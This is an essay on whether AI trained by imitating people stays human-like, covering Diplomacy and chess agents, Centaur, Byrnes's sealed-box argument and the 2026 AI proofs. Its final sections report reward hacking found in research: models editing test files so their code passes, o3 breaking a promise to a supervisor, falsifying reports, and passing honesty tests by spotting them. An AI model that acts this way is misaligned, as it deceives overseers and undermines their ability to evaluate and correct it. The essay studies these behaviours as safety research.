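In a tournament of 200 games played without talking, each game had one program and six people. The people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games, with average scores of 27% and 26%. An equal share would be about 14%. DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play, ranked 32nd with 13%, although it was superhuman at a two-player version of the game.

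The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. But three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. All three also named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

Cicero, a related agent, played the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained Cicero's language model on human games containing nearly 13 million messages. On its own, this model would have written typical messages, good and bad. A separate planner therefore chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was writing to, and the language model wrote a message to fit those moves. Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022 and sent 5,277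 messages. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

Diplomacy players often lie, so a faithful copy of them would lie too. Cicero's designers reduced the lying by basing each message on the move Cicero planned to make that turn. However, Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so an offer that matched the plan when Cicero sent it might no longer match by the end of the turn.

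### How a copy can beat its teachers

Diplodocus and Cicero were both designed to optimize a score, so they unsurprisingly outplayed most of the people they had learned from. A pure imitator can sometimes do this too. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three networks to continue the written record of chess games from Lichess. The networks trained on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, without being given the rules or shown a board. The 1000 and 1300 networks nevertheless reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data.

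They did so only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable options. At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move as often as it predicts people would. Near zero, it always chooses the most probable move. If a model has learned that 90% of people name Canberra as Australia's capital, it will name Canberra every time at this setting.

Suppose 1,000 weak players face the same position. Of these, 400 find the best move, and the other 600 make six different mistakes, 100 players each. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates the players perfectly chooses the best move 40% of the time. At 0.5, which means squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, it chooses the best move 73% of the time. Near zero, it practically always does, because no single mistake is as common as the best move.

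Zhang and colleagues prove that lowering the temperature is necessary for a copy to beat its best teacher in their setting, where all the teachers face the same situations. At a temperature of 1, the copy's average result is the average of its teachers' results. They also prove that a copy of a single teacher can outdo that teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random.

The method fails when people share a mistake. If 500 of the 1,000 players fall into the same trap and 400 find the best move, a low temperature makes the copy fall into the trap every time. The chess experiments showed a similar limit, since the network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in those players' moves, and suggest that this left fewer individual errors to cancel out.

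The gains came mostly from a small number of positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced the chance of winning. Lowering the temperature raised that chance by about two percentage points on average, according to Stockfish, but by more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

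Always choosing the move that people make most often in a position departs mildly from imitation. Each move is normal by itself, but no person plays that consistently.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, describe two more ways a model can outperform the experts it imitates. They invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts partial knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. As in chess, the experts' errors cancelled out. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

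A model can also benefit from experts who know different things. Majority voting fails on subjects that most people misunderstand, but the model can still learn the truth if the people who understand a subject write about it more than those who don't. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly kept to their own subjects. This probably explains much of why one chatbot can discuss both contract law and organic chemistry.

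The hardest questions are those that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know where an inventor was born, and another might know who governs that town. The model has to combine the two facts to say who governs the inventor's birthplace. It answered 34% of such questions correctly, while a simple guessing rule would get 20%. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right, because each step then needed only knowledge that some expert had. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

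Together, these results show that a pure imitator could be much more capable than any one person. They probably don't undermine Cohen and Hutter's argument about extinction, because knowing more facts and making fewer mistakes does not give a machine a new aim.

### Imitating people in psychology experiments

Centaur is an attempt to imitate human choices much more generally. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built it by further training an existing language model on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments written out in ordinary language. The collection includes more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people. In one common type of experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. The model reads the instructions and everything that has happened so far, then predicts the participant's next choice.

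The version published in *Nature*, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), presents Centaur as able to predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. Centaur also predicted the behaviour of participants who were not in its training data, and behaviour in some unfamiliar tasks. Critics soon objected to the tests and to the idea that predicting behaviour well amounts to modelling the mind.

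*Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* examines whether the model understands the tasks or relies on statistical patterns in the data. The researchers removed the instructions from some experiments, removed all the context from others, and gave misleading instructions in a third test. A person couldn't do the tasks properly under any of these conditions, so a model that simulated people should have done badly too, but Centaur's predictions were more accurate than that. Live Science asked the model's creators about the criticism and had received no response when it published its report.

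The tests without instructions seem less damaging than those with misleading instructions. Someone who has picked the left-hand machine nine times out of ten will probably pick it again, and a good predictor should use that pattern whether or not it understands the task. But people generally follow instructions, so a model that makes the same predictions when the instructions change is predicting behavior in the original experiment rather than the new one.

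Other critics examined whether the model has human limitations. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that nothing in the model imposes even the most basic constraints of the human mind, so simple changes to an experiment can produce wildly implausible behaviour. For instance, people can keep only a few digits in mind, while a language model can refer back to everything in its input. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers, a psychologist, and colleagues tested the model's short-term memory and reaction times and found that both differed considerably from people's.

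*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and describes Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur doesn't specify a mechanism of thought, and the same method would probably fit any data regular enough, even if it didn't come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly points out that comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a system that thinks from one that doesn't.

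Psychologists care about this because they want to explain the mind. A designer who only wants a machine to behave safely has more reason to worry about the memory tests, because Centaur predicted people well on the experiments it was built for but behaved unlike them when researchers tested it on something else.

### Copying one person

Copying a particular person is harder than copying people in general, because there is less data. Chess again offers the clearest measurements. *Matilda* (2026) reports that further training on one player's games lets Maia match another 4–5% of that player's moves, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the general model is often better. Maia4All, the method in *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025), needs only about 20 games from a new player. It first finds similar players among those it was trained on, and uses them as its starting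 point.

This works because individuals are mostly variations on a common pattern. It also means much of what the program predicts about you is based on people like you. That is fine for predicting typical choices, but it could mislead about unusual ones, where someone's own character matters most.

*Amadeus* (2026) describes how Joon Sung Park and colleagues used interviews and surveys to create language-model agents representing 1,052 real people. They tested the agents on attitudes, personality measures, economic games and experiments that the agents had not seen. In the 2024 version of the work, the agents predicted people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeated 80% of their answers after two weeks, their agent would match about 68% of them.

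Measuring accuracy this way is fair, since nobody should expect a copy to be more consistent than the original. But a high score can come partly from questions that most people answer alike. Surveys also record what people say they think and would do, so a copy that matches those answers might still be wrong about how the person would act with real power or under real pressure. Cohen's proposal to put copies of a household to work would depend on the copies getting that behavior right.

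### Does human data set a ceiling?

In 2017, AlphaGo Zero's creators wrote that expert data may impose a ceiling on systems that learn from it. David Silver, who led that work, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, applied the idea to AI in general in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have used most of the human data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. The most valuable new results, such as theorems that nobody has proved, are not in the data.

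A machine that imitates people also copies the mistakes of their time. If it were trained to reason like the physicists of 300 years ago, it would use Newton's mechanics, which people later improved on by testing ideas against the world. Silver and Sutton therefore want AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

The evidence from games partly supports them. An imitator that cancels out its teachers' errors and combines their expertise can still draw only on what they collectively knew, whereas AlphaGo Zero found corner sequences that no teacher knew. AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 also went beyond what humans had recorded, though the systems that made them had first learned from a great deal of human mathematics.

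The best reply is that experience teaches a machine only what its score measures. In Go, the rules determine who won, so a program can play millions of games without human input. Diplomacy also has exact scores, but self-play prepared DORA badly for human partners because the value of a move depended on how people would interpret it. An agent could learn this from experience with people, but that would take a lot of their time, and they would have to put up with its early attempts. Records of human behaviour provide much of the same knowledge in advance.

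Someone who favours imitation for the sake of safety can also accept the limit it places on a machine's abilities. A machine that pooled what everyone knows and made few careless errors would be extremely useful, even if it never discovered anything. But developers would have to refrain from going beyond imitation to improve performance. The strongest Diplomacy agents used imitation only as a guide while optimising for a score, and AlphaGo Zero did not use it at all.

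## Could a machine repeat what humanity did over its history?

Silver and Sutton's ceiling applies to machines that copy what people already know. A machine that copied how people discover things might get past it, as humanity has gone beyond what it once knew. Nobody in 30,000 BC could have taught a child metallurgy, but people with much the same brains later developed it.

The difference can go unnoticed for a long time. A chess program that has memorised every published opening may play the same moves as one that can work out new openings, until the game goes beyond the published ones.

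### Thousands of years in a sealed box

Byrnes, a physicist by training who now researches AI safety and the algorithms of the brain, proposed a way to tell the two apart. In February 2026 he published *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, which argues that a superintelligence would by default lie, cheat and disregard people's lives whenever this helped it achieve its goals. In the discussion that followed, he asked whether millions of language models, sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years, would make the kind of scientific and technological progress that people have made since 30,000 BC. He thinks this is fundamentally impossible for today's language models.

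Sealing the box matters because people normally choose the problems, notice the mistakes and put new discoveries into the next model's training data. One reader suggested that a line of models, such as the successive versions of ChatGPT, already learns continually, since complaints about one version shape the next. That description is reasonable, but it counts the developers and users as part of the learner, and the sealed box excludes them.

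Another reader pointed out that people don't create knowledge from nothing either. Scientists in a sealed room would have only the data they brought with them and whatever they could generate there. The models can experiment on the simulated world, but they could discover only the physics its designers put in. Mathematics is a fairer subject for the test because it needs little from outside.

### Why Byrnes expects the models to fail or turn ruthless

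An AI that acted at random would almost never found a successful company or a new science, so an AI that does these things must have some way to find effective actions. Byrnes knows of only two ways that work in practice. The AI can imitate people who already know what to do, or it can search for actions that bring about a result it wants, as a consequentialist system does. An imitator is not ruthless by default, because the people it copies are not. An AI that searches for results will by default use any means available, so it will treat a rule against lying, for example, as a rule against getting caught.

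Inside the box, the models have nobody to imitate, because nobody has ever done the new science. Byrnes's argument then goes roughly like this.

1. The models will come up with many half-formed ideas, and something has to select which ones to keep.
2. If they keep whatever seems right to them, errors will build on errors until the whole project goes off the rails. The selection therefore has to depend on results.
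3. The new knowledge has to go into the models' parameters, because a model cannot work with centuries of unfamiliar science merely by having it in the text it is reading.
4. As the centuries pass, more and more of what shapes the parameters comes from this selection, and less and less from people.
5. In the end, the models behave as selection for results has made them, and the decency they learned from human text is gone.

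In the second step, errors compound as they did for the racing kart, with nobody to correct them. To illustrate the fourth step, suppose a model starts with one unit of human text, and each century in the box adds one unit of the models' own discoveries. Human text makes up a tenth of everything the model has learned from after nine centuries, and a hundredth after 99.

### A month of category theory and an hour of linear algebra

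Byrnes says language models clearly capture deep and wide knowledge, but he has doubts about continual learning, which means gaining lasting new knowledge and skill while a system is in use.

Byrnes's example is a student, Joe, who spends a month on category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them. Byrnes accepts that a language model can imitate Joe both before and after the month. But he doesn't think it can imitate the change in Joe in a way that would carry over to a completely different subject. He expects that a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who had each spent such a month would learn category theory and all the usual beginners' misconceptions. He doesn't expect it to learn the general process of making sense of things, which it would need to invent a field of its own.

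A reader wondered whether good notes could replace lasting learning. Competent adults who could read and write but forgot everything after an hour might still invent anything if they took notes obsessively and kept improving how they took them.

Byrnes replied, "Obviously not." He pictured a series of people from a century before linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors. Each person works for one hour, leaves notes for the next and is then replaced. Linear algebra has many concepts that depend on each other, including bases, determinants and eigenvectors. A newcomer needs much more than an hour to get comfortable with the concepts in the notes, so nobody would ever be ready to add the next one, even with better notes or more people.

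This is convincing about people, but a language model can read a textbook in seconds, so the comparison holds only if the model has a limit like the one-hour shift. In March 2026, Byrnes gave a reason to think it does, in the discussion of his next post on the subject, *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*.

Language models are built on the transformer, a type of network that passes text through a fixed number of layers. The model starts again at the first layer for each word it produces. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. A model that learned these concepts in training has them in its parameters from the start, but if they are all new, it has to work them out in order as it goes through the layers, and Byrnes argues that it will run out of layers.

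One reader replied that the model can write down its conclusions and build on them. With 100 layers and 10,000 written words, the chain of computation could be a million steps long. But a conclusion reached in the last layer can get back to the first only through the choice of the next word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, each choice carries at most about 17 bits. Byrnes added that the model's notes just make the textbook longer, and that the model has to read the whole thing "with fresh eyes" for every word.

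The reader still thought that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suited its own early layers, and to try a different explanation when one wasn't working. That might be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human invention of linear algebra. The reader also doubted that AIs would need to learn anything so deep on the job to automate AI research, since the necessary concepts in statistics and computer science already exist.

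Byrnes has proposed removing linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, from a model's training data, then giving the trained model some linear algebra textbooks and asking it tricky questions that go beyond them. He strongly predicts that the model would fail, but nobody has tried the experiment. A failure would be hard to interpret, because the training data would also lack most of modern physics, statistics and computer science, and those gaps might explain the failure.

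### Wouldn't a perfect imitator learn as people do?

People learn, so a machine that can't learn is a poor imitation of a person. One reader of the February post therefore thought Byrnes had found a fault in language models and wrongly blamed it on imitation.

Byrnes had already argued about this in 2025 with Cole Wyeth, who had proposed a safety plan that relied on Cohen and Hutter's claim that pure imitation is probably safe. Wyeth thought that a good enough imitation of a human would also learn. Byrnes responded with a thought experiment about AlphaZero, a relative of AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess. Someone trains AlphaZero to a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, then trains a transformer on a record of every stage of its improvement. Byrnes asked whether the transformer, with no further changes to its parameters, could extrapolate the improvement to a rating of 3500, far above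 any human.

Wyeth agreed that it couldn't, but he thought a future imitation learner might if it could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero would have needed.

Gwern Branwen suggested how a language model could do something similar for Go. A board position takes a few hundred tokens to write out, along with an estimate of the value of each point, so about 200 positions fit into 200,000 tokens. That is enough to consider 14 promising moves and 14 replies to each. The model would use the later positions to correct its estimates for the first one, train on the corrections and repeat. Byrnes had no particular objection to this but pointed out that such a model would be changing its parameters according to what works in Go. That makes it a learning algorithm, so the argument that imitation is safe no longer applies to it. He compared it to a Pac-Man program that starts by copying players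 who are kind to the ghosts and then trains to raise its score, which would soon make it stop being kind.

Wyeth was instead suggesting that training could search a family of learning algorithms for the one that best matches how a person learns. Imitation would be used to choose the algorithm, which would then do the learning. Byrnes accepted that this could work in principle if the family included human learning, but asked why one wouldn't just run a million copies of Joe at 100 times normal speed and have them solve AI safety. Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate someone faithfully for 1,000 years, and that it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do, since nobody has lived that long. He also wanted a plan that could eventually go beyond human ability. They had not resolved the disagreement when Byrnes left the conversation.

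Wyeth's point about 1,000 years is a serious difficulty for anyone hoping to fill the box with imitators. Many people have left records of learning a subject, so a machine could perhaps learn to imitate how people learn. But there are very few records of civilisations developing over thousands of years, and none of a civilisation made up of copies that never die.

*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* makes the stronger claim that the whole approach is impractical. Once imitation training ends, the model's parameters stay fixed, yet it has to mimic what a real learner achieves by changing its parameters millions of times. Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out where millions of steps of learning lead is to carry them out, which means running the learning algorithm itself rather than imitating it.

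One commenter thought this was an argument against transformers rather than against imitation. A transformer with D layers can carry out only about D steps of learning each time it processes its text, however it is trained. A network with a large memory that it keeps updating wouldn't have this limit. Byrnes agreed that such a network could exist in principle, but doubted that training would ever produce it or that it would run at a reasonable cost.

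Some experiments have tested this with a method called algorithm distillation, in which researchers record a reinforcement learner as it improves at a task, train a network on the record and test whether the network goes on improving. A reader cited a paper in which the network's score rose faster than that of the learner it imitated. Byrnes suspected that the network had seen the learner's later and better attempts. If a friend needs 20 tries to beat the final opponent in a video game, and you watch and then do it in two, you have learned how to beat that opponent without learning how to learn. A fairer test would stop the record while the learner was still improving, then see whether the network discovered anything better than it had been shown. The reader conceded having misread the graph, but mentioned a newer system that had trained on many artificial tasks and could then learn unfamiliar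 ones.

Another reader offered a small counterexample, a network they had trained on 50-step records to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The network kept learning successfully until step 100. The rule needs little more than a running count and an average for each machine, which is far simpler than inventing linear algebra. But the result suggests that a network can copy a way of learning and keep using it beyond the length of its examples, at least when that way of learning is very simple.

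### Could the models stay decent while they learned?

Several readers thought the models could learn in the box without becoming ruthless. People are a precedent, since they developed science by pursuing results and most are not ruthless. One reader suggested that a language model picks up something like human social instincts from human text and could use them to guide its later learning. Byrnes agrees that social instincts keep people from being ruthless. But evolution built those instincts into the brain, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into an AI that learns from results.

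Another reader favoured repeating character training, which rewards a model for acting in line with a written description of good character. This reader thought it more than 50% likely that such training would keep AIs nice if it were done before and during continual learning. Repeating the training would limit its dilution, because if a tenth of the new training material in each century concerned character, its share would never fall to zero, however long the box stayed shut.

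Byrnes replied that character training works because, in human writing, people who say they will be honest usually go on to be honest. If everyone who had ever written "I will be honest" had then told a lie, the same training would produce a liar. The further the models move from human text, the less reason we have to expect the training to work. Byrnes also doubts that designers could solve this by having an unchanging copy of the original model judge the later ones. He thinks that models under strong pressure to please a fixed judge would learn to fool it, and that weak pressure would eventually fail to correct their drift.

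The judge would also fall behind. After a few centuries, it would be like a Roman magistrate hearing a securities fraud case, who might have excellent values but still be unable to tell what the defendant had done.

The reader also argued that people's values affect what they learn from experience. People often set a difficult goal that fits their values, then learn whatever helps them achieve it. If they notice that success is harming something they care about, they may change course. People also learn a great deal just from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor the pursuit of a result. Byrnes answered that surprise corrects beliefs about the world but doesn't determine what to do. Choosing what to do includes choosing what to think about next, so the problem arises even for a machine that only thinks.

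That deals with surprise, but the point about goals is harder to dismiss. A chemist looking for a cure learns from whether each reaction worked, and that feedback doesn't reward unkindness. Selection for results erodes decency only where ruthlessness gets better results and nobody stops it. But the box stays shut for thousands of years, and the models would have to notice and correct very small advantages throughout that time. If a ruthless habit spreads just 1% faster than a decent one in each generation, its ratio to the decent one grows about 21,000-fold over 1,000 generations.

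### What AI proved in 2026

In March 2026, Byrnes could still support his view by noting that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. Much stronger evidence about what the models could do emerged over the following months.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with more such pairs than those based on a square grid, which mathematicians had generally believed were essentially the best possible. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. Each advance solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on one.

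The pace then increased. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that in October it released 706 significant results at once. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, puts the October total at 722 manuscripts.

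On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams thinks this is probably more Lean than people have written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs.

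Imitation was only part of the training behind these results. OpenAI described the model behind the May result as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train an earlier general-purpose model, which reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to The Decoder, that earlier model reasoned for hours in ordinary text without mathematical software, and experts criticised OpenAI for revealing so little about the model's design and data. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the later models' ability comes from copying people and how much comes from training for results.

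Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Mathematics is unusually easy to test, so it is a good subject for training on results.

### Did any of these systems build a new field?

The Riemann proof is the best candidate. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March that proving the hypothesis would require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. From Alpöge's account, the proof looks more like a new connection. It adapts an argument that the mathematician Stepanov used for an easier version of the problem, which depends on a property called multiplicity that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge had been working on how to combine two quite different ideas in a simplified setting,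 and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem.

Claude then suggested replacing multiplicity with a long chain of theta lifts, an established operation that turns one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Studying the primes up to X would require about √X lifts, or about a million for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

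Willison (2026) had compared the August results with Tao's idea of "big mathematics", in which people keep the creative parts of a problem and AI does most of the technical work. Alpöge and Claude didn't divide the work that way, since Claude supplied one of the most creative steps. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes that their proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding Claude. Anthropic had earlier asked Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed but produced a different result that extended mathematicians' existing ideas.

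Alpöge's timeline of the advances covers about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16. It begins with one of the results that OpenAI released in October, so one AI discovery contributed to another within weeks. This is a small example of what the box requires, but a person chose the October result and applied it to the new problem.

### What survives of Byrnes's argument

In February, Byrnes claimed that language models owed their abilities almost entirely to imitation, and that systems powered mainly by imitation would never figure things out far beyond what people had already done. After the Riemann proof, it's very hard to maintain both claims about current models. The easiest way for him to resolve the conflict is to say that these models no longer rely mainly on imitation.

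In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes wrote that somebody might find a way for language models to go far past human data by drawing on the full power of consequentialism, though he expected a different kind of AI to get there first. That expectation now looks much weaker, but his warning about safety doesn't depend on it, because he thought both routes led to ruthless AI. The proofs are little help in judging that claim, because a ruthless search for a valid proof is mostly harmless, like the chess playing and computer chip design that Byrnes has said he's happy for ruthless AIs to do.

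The proofs are also evidence against the idea that a model gets lost whenever its work contains a lot of new, connected material. The October result was almost certainly too recent to be in Claude's original training data, and a proof of 17 million lines contains very many new statements that depend on each other. However, theta lifts and Stepanov's argument were already in the mathematical literature. Byrnes distinguishes learning a new concept from combining familiar ones. His example is that anyone can imagine a fuzzy pink microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium full of bunnies without learning anything first. Similarly, he argues that someone who had read code day and night for a century could do programming tasks that take a person eight hours without learning anything new.

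The distinction is reasonable, but Byrnes needs to say in advance where it lies. Almost any proof, even one that founded a new field, is a combination of known ideas if you break it into small enough pieces. The discoveries of 2026 don't show clearly where the distinction lies, though his linear algebra experiment would.

The claim about the box itself hasn't been tested, because nobody has left a group of models alone for the equivalent of centuries to see whether they invent one field and then another that depends on it. In 2026, people chose famous problems for the models and decided what to do with the answers.

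Lean doesn't remove the need for people either. In March, a reader asked Byrnes about a new system that had made mathematical progress using Lean to check its proofs. Byrnes replied that people did mathematics long before proof-checking software existed, so they must have some other way of telling good ideas from bad ones. Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but not that a definition is worth having. Someone who invented matrices in the box couldn't learn from Lean that these were more useful than a thousand other grids of numbers.

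Claude's explanation of the Riemann proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Häggström, and experts told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short outline made no sense to them. Alpöge expects others to greatly simplify the proof. Williams reports that mathematicians hope to find new ideas in it, but that it's too early to say whether it contains any. Mathematicians are now deciding what to keep, which is the first step in Byrnes's argument. A model might be able to do this well, but the proofs of 2026 don't show whether it can.

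### Continual learning by other means

Developers are trying to add continual learning to language models, whether or not it counts as imitation. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

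*Prosaic Continual Learning* expects notes and longer contexts to be quite useful over 2026 and 2027, even if models' parameters don't change. Its examples show that models differ in how well they use notes. Given an irrelevant note about an apple, Claude ignored it, while Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares models that rely on context to people with amnesia, because they lose everything they learn when the conversation ends. It argues that methods which change the parameters may be closer than most people assume. For example, in February 2026 the company Sakana described a network that reads a document and immediately produces an adjustment to a language model's parameters. Byrnes thought the idea was cool but did not count it as real continual learning.

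Any of these methods could make a model more useful without getting it through a thousand years in the box, but they would still make it harder to rely on the model's likeness to people. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single, unchanging model. Byrnes made a similar point to Wyeth about dangerous skills. A test on the day of release can't show how good a model will be at breaking into computers after studying the subject for a long time.

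## Does human-like conduct survive training for results?

Even without continual learning, developers change how today's leading models behave after those models have learned to predict human text. They do this through further training, much of it reinforcement learning. An argument that pure imitation is safe therefore applies to such a model only until prediction training ends.

### What the later training selects

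*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude after it has learned to predict text. Claude trains on AI-written documents about how it should behave, then on sample conversations, and then by reinforcement learning in many environments, each a set of tasks with a way to score them. Claude still learns from the documents and conversations by imitation, although a model wrote much of that material for this purpose.

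In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them. The grader may be a network that predicts which answers people prefer, or a program that checks a result, for instance by running tests on code.

Suppose a model that learned from human programmers attempts a difficult bug 1,000 times. In 999 attempts it tries to fix the bug, and a fifth of these succeed. In the other attempt it rewrites the tests so that they pass, which always works. If each round of training teaches the model to imitate only the attempts that passed, and honest attempts still succeed a fifth of the time, the ratio of cheating to honest attempts grows fivefold every round. After five rounds, about three-quarters of the attempts are cheating.

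Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two open models on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026).

Outsiders don't know exactly how much of training now goes into this stage, because developers rarely publish the split for their leading models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, write that prediction typically takes most of the computing and data, citing reports on open models from 2025. But the balance is shifting. Højmark and colleagues describe the leading companies as massively scaling up reinforcement learning, and Kutasov and colleagues say the range of tasks is also growing quickly.

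A training stage's share of computing is a poor guide to its influence on behaviour. A base model can already behave in many ways, and the theorem about KL penalties implies that a small departure from that model can turn a rare behaviour into a routine one.

### Does o3 side with its users or its grader?

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

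They generated thousands of fake memos, articles and manuals in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style it has learned the grader likes, the grader's preferences influence the model more than the users' preferences do.

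An earlier design, in which the documents gave only one authority's preference, didn't work. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Putting two authorities in conflict prevents this kind of inference from confusing the result.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the later versions hadn't simply become more impressionable. Of the four tests that the researchers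 examined most closely, though, the trend was clear on two and mixed on the others.

They also tried the method on honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it can't finish its task without the tool. In the documents, a grader wants the task finished and leaders want honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

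| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

Differences between percentages can mislead near 0% and 100%, where there is little room left to move. For the style tests, Højmark and colleagues therefore compare log-odds:

ln[p / (1 − p)] − ln[q / (1 − q)]

where p is the rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it, and q is the rate when the other authority does. Applied to the promises, this gives about 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one. In other words, believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise, and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68.

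The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any documents. So the difference between the two copies came from the one that had learned the grader rewarded honesty, which kept its promise 91% of the time. This is a problem for evaluators, because a model like this could pass an honesty test just by working out that the test measured honesty. The researchers found the same pattern in a second test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports to succeed.

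The two models that Redwood had trained sided with the grader more on a simple choice of coding style after they learned to cheat. The measure rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The fake documents never mentioned editing tests, so both models seem to have learned a broader interest in pleasing the grader along with the cheating.

The trend in o3 may not be general, since it comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, since they had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.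 Olmo's training may not have produced any reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed Olmo's beliefs enough to reveal it.

### Why varied training might favour the grader

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

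For example, suppose a training run has 10,000 rounds, spread evenly over 10 environments. A skill that helps in only one environment gets 1,000 rounds of practice. If the same run is spread over 1,000 environments, that skill gets only 10 rounds. But a habit of working out what the grader wants can earn reward in all 10,000 rounds in both cases.

In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate by the end of training even if it is very improbable at the start, as long as training is varied enough. Each time the starting probability drops tenfold, the variety of training has to increase by a roughly constant factor to offset it.

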